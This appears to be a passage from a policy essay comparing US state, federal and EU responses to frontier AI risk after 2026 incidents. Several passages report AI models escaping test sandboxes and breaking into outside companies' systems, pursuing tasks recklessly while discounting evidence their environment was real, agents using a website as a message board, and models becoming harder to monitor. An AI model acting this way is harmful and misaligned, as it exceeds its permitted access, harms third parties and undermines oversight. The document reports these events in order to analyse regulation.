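California's disclosure law probably did not displace a stronger one, at least in 2025, because Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill and legislators did not send him another. In New York, the weaker text replaced a ban on dangerous releases that both houses had approved. If the sponsors had refused Hochul's changes, she might have vetoed the bill, leaving New York with neither the ban nor an office to watch developers. But the sponsors could have tried again in 2026, when that year's AI incidents would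 have made a veto harder to defend.

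## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

The three readings of SB 1047's defeat imply different government reactions to a serious AI accident. In summer 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computer systems, which makes it possible to compare what politicians would consider before and after. By September, leading US senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, which went further than SB 1047. But by early December, none of the new federal proposals had become law, and California's were still recommendations.

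### What changed over the summer

In July OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days later, as the policy newsletter The Framework (2026) noted.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four more cases, in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case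 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

Some researchers also left the laboratories and issued public warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) linked the break-ins and these warnings to growing pressure on Congress and President Trump.

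Before the incidents, California's transparency law was the only state frontier AI safety law in force, though New York and Illinois had passed similar ones. The federal government relied on Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On August 4, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

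### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On September 18 Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited attempts to create biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order set three deadlines for the state's Government Operations Agency:

- By November 16, 2026, recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts.
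- By May 1, 2027, publish the criteria and application process for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that review AI models for safety risks.
- By December 1, 2027, put into practice a new law on AI auditors.

The recommendations had to assess four ideas. The first two were requiring large developers to let verification organizations work inside their laboratories, and to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently checked. The third was requiring them to have a "kill switch" for each frontier model, with regular checks that it worked. The fourth was widening the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of the summer, most of which SB 53 probably did not cover.

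Much of this resembles SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly audits, be able to shut down their models and report a broader range of incidents. Placing auditors inside laboratories would go further than SB 1047. But Newsom did not ask the agency to assess the bill's central rule, that a developer must take reasonable care and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

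The order binds state agencies, not developers. Newsom asked officials whether a kill switch requirement would be feasible and effective, but did not impose one. Nobody can sue California for failing to carry out the order, because it creates no enforceable rights. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, could relax the order's 2027 deadlines, but he would need the legislature to repeal the laws behind them.

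Newsom had signed those two laws earlier in September. Governor of California identifies them as SB 813, which sets up the system of verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 is the voluntary testing bill that Hinton and Bengio supported in 2025. Neither law requires developers to prevent catastrophic harm or lets officials block a model, and no bill that would do either appears to have reached Newsom in 2026. Legislators had little time to write one because their session ended on August 31, before some of the most alarming disclosures.

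*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) came out five days after the order and named four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. None of the four had led Newsom's 2024 group.

Their advice helped produce recommendations that went beyond the order's four ideas. Under them, California itself would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, which the order had not mentioned. These proposals cover the second and third degrees of restraint, and possibly the fourth if officials set the cap at zero.

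This is a large change for a governor who vetoed a milder bill two years earlier. It fits his veto message, which demanded evidence of demonstrable risks, because the break-ins supplied some. But Newsom published the recommendations seven weeks after his last deadline for signing that year's bills and less than two months before leaving office, so he could recommend a shutdown power without having to sign it into law, use it or answer to the companies it affected. The change is better evidence of what an ambitious Democrat now thinks voters want than of what a sitting governor would accept.

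### The Senate talks

The most notable change in Washington was that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on US state AI laws a year earlier, were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune's support gave the bill better prospects than most.

According to Rozen's sources, the senators were discussing three main provisions. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. US states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

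Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) also reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would then have to justify its precautions on request, not only after being sued. The senators had not agreed how strong the power to block should be.

They also disagreed on the bill's scope. Cruz wrote that he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Taken literally, this would leave out the break-ins that had made the talks urgent. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said meaningful legislation would require the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks and weapons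 development.

The talks quickly lost momentum. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far to go. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters on September 15 that he did not expect a vote soon. Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch that day, and several told Roll Call they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

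By then the House had only one week of meetings planned before the November 3 election, and the Senate had three. On September 16, Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said that he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

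The stall is only modest evidence that senators were unwilling to restrain AI. They never voted, and a bill that combines a new federal power with limits on US state laws would normally take much longer than a month to negotiate. But the Republican lunch suggests that even at the height of public alarm, AI was not at the top of the majority party's agenda.

### September 29: one bill and one promise

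On the day the stall became public, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote if no senator objects. Its main provisions, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), were:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
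- Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz stopped the bill by objecting. Any senator could have done the same, so the result does not show how a majority would have voted. Warner had not even obtained a bill number and probably expected an objection.

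Enforceable standards would place the bill in the second degree of restraint. The 45 days would have addressed a weakness of SB 1047, under which California's attorney general might have learned of a model's dangers only after its release. Warner had asked for less time in an earlier bill, which PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes as giving the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release and fining companies at least $100,000 for each day they made a model available without complying. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $36.5 million, which a successful frontier developer could easily afford.

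But access before release would not have solved the problem that prompted the bill, because the models broke into other companies' systems during tests, which can happen before a developer decides to release a model. Warner's security controls might have helped, depending on what the board required. California's recommendations address this danger more directly because they cover training and development.

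Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Warner could meet that objection by adding court review, so it gives some support to the reading that the problem was the bill's quality. Cruz also demanded a separate concession, that federal standards deal with the "patchwork" of US state laws. He warned against legislating hastily, but this is less convincing because his own talks had not been making progress.

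Trump met technology executives at the White House, and later that day they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also includes protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems.

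The accord is a promise, so it does not count as any degree of government restraint. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

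Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of profit. His concern is reasonable, because a developer that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor that does not.

Voluntary promises can lead to laws. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps", and the Republican senator Thom Tillis wanted Congress to write some of the industry's own rules into law. But the accord also gave politicians a reason to wait. After the meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles to reporters and did not commit to any legislation.

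Johnson did not speak for every Republican. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing of models before deployment. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already had a bill to create a testing program in the Energy Department. Testing alone, like an audit, would most resemble a disclosure requirement.

### A ban and a company's own draft

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would apply to existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*). The bill is the only main federal proposal in the fourth degree,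 and it has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only if officials first convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and the draft would override some US state laws. Anthropic said the wording on those laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

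The draft is still a notable change for Anthropic. In 2024 the company objected to a proposal to let California seek court orders before any harm occurred, but it has now accepted a version of that power at the federal level.

The Senate proposal and Anthropic's draft involve courts at different stages. Suppose officials have strong but incomplete evidence that a model due for release on Monday could guide a novice through making a virus. Under a power like the one the senators discussed, officials could block the release, and the company would have to sue to lift the order. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to win in court first. If the judge needed more evidence, the company could release the model in the meantime. Anthropic's approach protects companies better against mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it would be much less useful in an emergency.

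### November and the next Congress

A month before the election, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. Democrats then won control of the House, which they will take over in January 2027. Two proposals from the autumn seem designed for that Congress:

- Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it does not override stronger US state laws.
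- Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It too would let US states adopt stronger protections, but its degree of restraint will depend on a text that they have yet to introduce.

Both proposals move away from the broad preemption that turned many Democrats and safety groups against the June draft. This may win votes in the new House. But Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with state laws, so the same change could make a bill harder to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

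In the new Congress, Johnson will no longer control which bills reach the House floor, but Trump will still be able to veto legislation, and his position is unclear. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' report *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

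In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. The old Congress still had about four weeks left.

### How much became binding

The table lists the main measures, using "draft" for anything that still needs a legislature's approval.

| Measure | Kind | Degree of restraint on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
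|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Law | None directly; they set rules for verifiers and auditors | Signed in September; agencies preparing to carry them out |
| Executive Order N-9-26, California | Order | None; it binds state agencies | First deadline passed, two more in 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Draft | Duty, power to block, possibly a ban | No law yet |
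| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Draft | Duty and power to block | Stalled before the election |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft (introduced) | Duty and power to block | Not law |
| Warner's September bill | Draft | Duty | Stopped by Cruz's objection |
| White House accord | Promise | None | Signed in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft (introduced) | Ban | Not law |
| Anthropic's bill | Draft | Power to block, through a court | Under revision |
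| FRONTIER Act | Draft (introduced) | Disclosure, with audits | Under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft (outline) | Not yet clear | Published in November |

The two California laws are the only new legislation in the table. Legislators were already considering SB 813 in 2025, so the 2026 incidents did not inspire it. Every measure that would let officials stop a model is still a draft.

If governments are unwilling to restrain AI, a serious accident should bring more attention but no binding limits, and so far that has happened. But very little time has passed. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting almost eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and the Dodd–Frank Act on financial regulation 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It passed the Patriot Act only six weeks after the September 11 attacks, but those attacks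 killed almost 3,000 people. The AI incidents were break-ins, so they are a weaker test of how governments would respond to a disaster.

The stronger proposals may also have had causes other than the incidents. Models were becoming more capable, an election was approaching, and the heads of AI companies were asking for rules, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported. Kuang pointed out that Newsom had vetoed a kill switch requirement in 2024, before the incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared so quickly that its sponsors may have started writing it before OpenAI's model escaped.

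The talks are still hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that lawmakers are unwilling to restrain AI. Thune and Cruz had little reason to discuss a power to block models if they considered any such limit unacceptable, although negotiating commits them to much less than voting would. Those who instead blame a few powerful opponents can cite Johnson, Cruz and Trump, but nobody has shown that majorities in both chambers would pass a strong bill if those three did not stand in the way.

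The lack of a law is only weak evidence so far, as an invented example shows. Suppose an unwilling government would have a 95% chance of passing no binding limit in the three months after the September disclosures. A willing one might still have an 85% chance, because legislation is slow and an election was in the way. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that the government was unwilling should now be about 53% confident (0.95 divided by 1.80). If there is still no binding limit at the end of 2027, the two probabilities might be 90% and 40%, and the same person should be about 69% confident.

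## The European Union's frontier AI rules compared with the American results

The European Union (EU) already has the kind of law that US senators were still discussing in autumn 2026. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand that a developer take a dangerous model off the European market. By early December the Commission had not publicly used that power.

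### What the Act requires of developers

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

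Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, officials presume that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and the US state laws, and the Act sets no minimum training cost. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the national governments can object. It can also designate a smaller model, and its guidance mentions a model's autonomy and use of tools as possible reasons. This power largely meets Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models.

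An annotated copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, lists four extra duties for developers of these models:

- Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
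- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The Act covers more kinds of harm than SB 1047 would have, because its risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its duty to mitigate risks goes beyond the US state transparency laws, which let developers choose their precautions. But developers do not need permission to release a model, and the Act does not specify how much risk is too much.

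### What the Commission can do

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | Power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code | The documents must be insufficient, or officials must be investigating a systemic risk |
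| 93 | Require a developer to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The violation must be intentional or negligent, and the developer can respond first |

A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act can receive the same fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

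Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the article does not set this condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A developer would probably argue that a recall without an evaluation was disproportionate, and a court might agree.

The Commission can act without a court's approval, but developers can challenge its decisions afterwards. In this respect the Act is closer to the Senate proposal of September 2026 than to Anthropic's draft, which would require officials to convince a judge first. The Act combines the second degree of restraint, a legal duty to prevent harm, with the third, a public power to withdraw a model.

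Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the frontier rules survived

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add such rules. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents member governments.

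In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly derailed the negotiations by circulating a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" of these models through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about their models but would not at first face penalties for breaking the codes. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, much as Andrew Ng and Newsom later argued about SB 1047.

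France and Germany each had a young company they hoped would compete with the Americans. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, lobbied against rules for the underlying models. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha, a German developer that also opposed strict rules for models, announced in the same month as the three governments' paper that it had raised more than $500 million. The timing and O's government background suggest that the companies had influence, but both governments also had their own reasons to want a European AI industry. Italy joined them even though it had no comparable company to protect.

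On December 8, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed on a compromise. All general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and those with systemic risk would have stricter ones. Developers could use a code of practice to show compliance, which kept part of the three governments' idea but put binding law behind it. Developers of open-source models received some exemptions unless their models posed systemic risk. The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations probably covered only one or two models at the time, neither European, which made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept.

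France continued to object into 2024, but representatives of all 27 governments approved the text on February 2. The European Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

### The Code of Practice and the companies that refused it

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired one of the groups behind its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

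Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to decide in advance which systemic risks they would accept. They must then decide on that basis whether to continue developing or releasing a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the chapter goes far beyond the industry's existing practices and that companies must repeat the whole process before major updates as well as new releases.

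The weakness is that each company sets its own criteria. A developer is still the first to judge whether its model is safe enough, as it would have been under SB 1047, but it must explain its reasoning to officials, who can overrule it.

About 26 companies initially signed the EU's AI code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, Euronews (2025) reported. Aleph Alpha signed too, and Anthropic is on the European Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused, saying "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also found no Chinese companies on the list.

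Google and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier, but their signatures are weak evidence that they changed their minds, because the AI Act was already binding and the code was the easiest way to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does so. Christoph adds that such companies can expect more requests for information. The signatures do suggest that large developers can tolerate a duty to mitigate catastrophic risk when they cannot stop that duty from becoming law.

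### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act. The changes were in force by the end of July 2026. They delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028.

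The package also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The package left the frontier rules almost unchanged. The Commission's July 2026 edition of the Act marks the passages that the package amended, and there are none in the articles on evaluating models, withdrawing them and fining their developers. Enforcement of these rules began on the planned date. The AI Office also gained responsibility for supervising products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

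The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. But the high-risk rules would also burden thousands of European businesses, while the systemic-risk rules mostly affect a few American developers. Colorado also postponed and then replaced a law on AI in hiring and similar decisions. In both places, rules on uses were harder to sustain than their supporters had hoped, which is some evidence against the view that governments would readily restrain AI if the law regulated uses instead of models.

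### Enforcement by early December 2026

The European Commission has started to enforce the frontier AI rules, but cautiously. In its guidance, it calls informal talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. More than 30 companies received one. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most of them had no existing informal contact with the office.

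The summer's break-ins gave the Commission a more difficult case. On September 11 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. By then OpenAI had filed a report about another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian website as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents promptly.

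In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

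Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into each company and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said they raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that come from a model's development. The Commission could argue that a developer breaches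 this duty if it tests a model carelessly and later sells it. If that argument fails, the EU can order a dangerous model off the market but can do little about one that causes harm in the laboratory.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough experts, officials have to rely on what companies tell them. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

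### If a developer publishes a serious risk and releases the model anyway

The US state transparency laws would not stop a developer from releasing a model after publishing evidence that it could help a novice make a deadly virus despite its safeguards. The same release in Europe would probably violate the AI Act, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, so publishing the evidence would not be enough. The developer could argue that its safeguards were adequate, since the Act does not define an acceptable risk, but its own report would make this hard to believe. If it had signed the code and its report showed a risk above its own limit, it would also have broken its commitment under the code.

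The Commission could then demand more information, test the model and require better safeguards. It could also ask the company to withdraw the model from the European market, perhaps without waiting for an evaluation, because the company had already supplied the evidence. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it. The Commission would have much stronger powers than officials in any US state.

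The Commission may act but does not have to, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision. A small office could need weeks or months to prepare one that would survive in court. For an open-weight model, a recall would come too late. The Commission also has no power over a release outside the EU. A company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep selling it in the United States, where someone could use it to make a virus that would spread to Europe.

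### Four explanations for the different result

The obvious explanation is that nobody in the EU had Newsom's veto power. The Council normally approves laws if 15 of the 27 countries agree and together have at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population, more than the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also requires a fourth country. French president Emmanuel Macron criticized the deal within days. If he could have vetoed it alone, the frontier rules might have failed or become much weaker. This explanation fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players and is some of the best support for the blockage reading.

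The AI Act's size may also have protected its frontier rules. The Act bans some uses of AI and regulates many others, so governments that rejected the part on general-purpose models risked losing years of work on the rest. A large law also lets negotiators trade concessions. In December 2023, for example, the Parliament accepted exceptions that several governments wanted for police use of live facial recognition. SB 1047 was a standalone bill, so Newsom could veto it without giving up anything else he cared about. However, bundling does not always protect a controversial provision. The US Senate easily removed the moratorium on state AI laws from an even larger package.

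European politicians may also have found the rules easier to accept because most of the companies they restrain are American. France and Germany, which had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, resisted the rules, which supports this explanation. So does the decision to delay the high-risk rules but not the frontier ones. But Hochul refused a legal duty to prevent harm even though New York has far fewer frontier developers than California, so having few such companies was not enough there.

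The last explanation is Europe's tradition of product regulation. EU law already lets officials withdraw or recall unsafe toys and appliances, and the AI Act uses the same terms. Its recall power for AI models partly followed this existing pattern, and does not necessarily show that lawmakers thought catastrophic AI risk justified unusual measures. The difference from the United States is one of habit and degree, since American officials can also order recalls of some products, such as cars.

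Comparing the EU with California cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the EU had all four factors and California had none. The timing also differed. European negotiators reached their deal nine months before Newsom's veto, when fewer companies had large businesses to protect. New York offers a little evidence about one factor, but it matches California on the others. A better test would be an American legislature passing a European-style duty over a governor's objection, or an EU country with a major frontier developer supporting a recall of that developer's model.

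The AI Act shows that the failure of SB 1047 does not generalize to all governments. European governments accepted a duty that two American governors refused, even though the Act is less precise than SB 1047 about how dangerous a model must be before its release is illegal. This also counts against the idea that vague drafting alone defeated the American bills.

The EU's AI Act is much weaker evidence that the EU would actually stop a dangerous model. Legislators can create a power without deciding whom to use it against or facing the consequences of using it. Withdrawing a leading model would cut off millions of European users and might provoke retaliation from the US government. The Commission could have the same power under Article 93 whether or not it was willing to accept those consequences.

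The EU's record with online platforms suggests that it will use its powers over AI developers eventually, but slowly. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. It issued the first fine two years later, in December 2025. Even an unused power may make companies more careful, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer added a safeguard because of the AI Act or would have added it anyway.

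Governments without a frontier AI law can sometimes act faster than those with one. Cornelißen cites the US blocks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 as an example of how suddenly European users can lose access. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by then, so whether a government has a law like the AI Act is an imperfect guide to what its officials will do. If the Commission restricted a popular model over its developer's objections, that would be far better evidence that Europe will restrain AI than the text of the Act.
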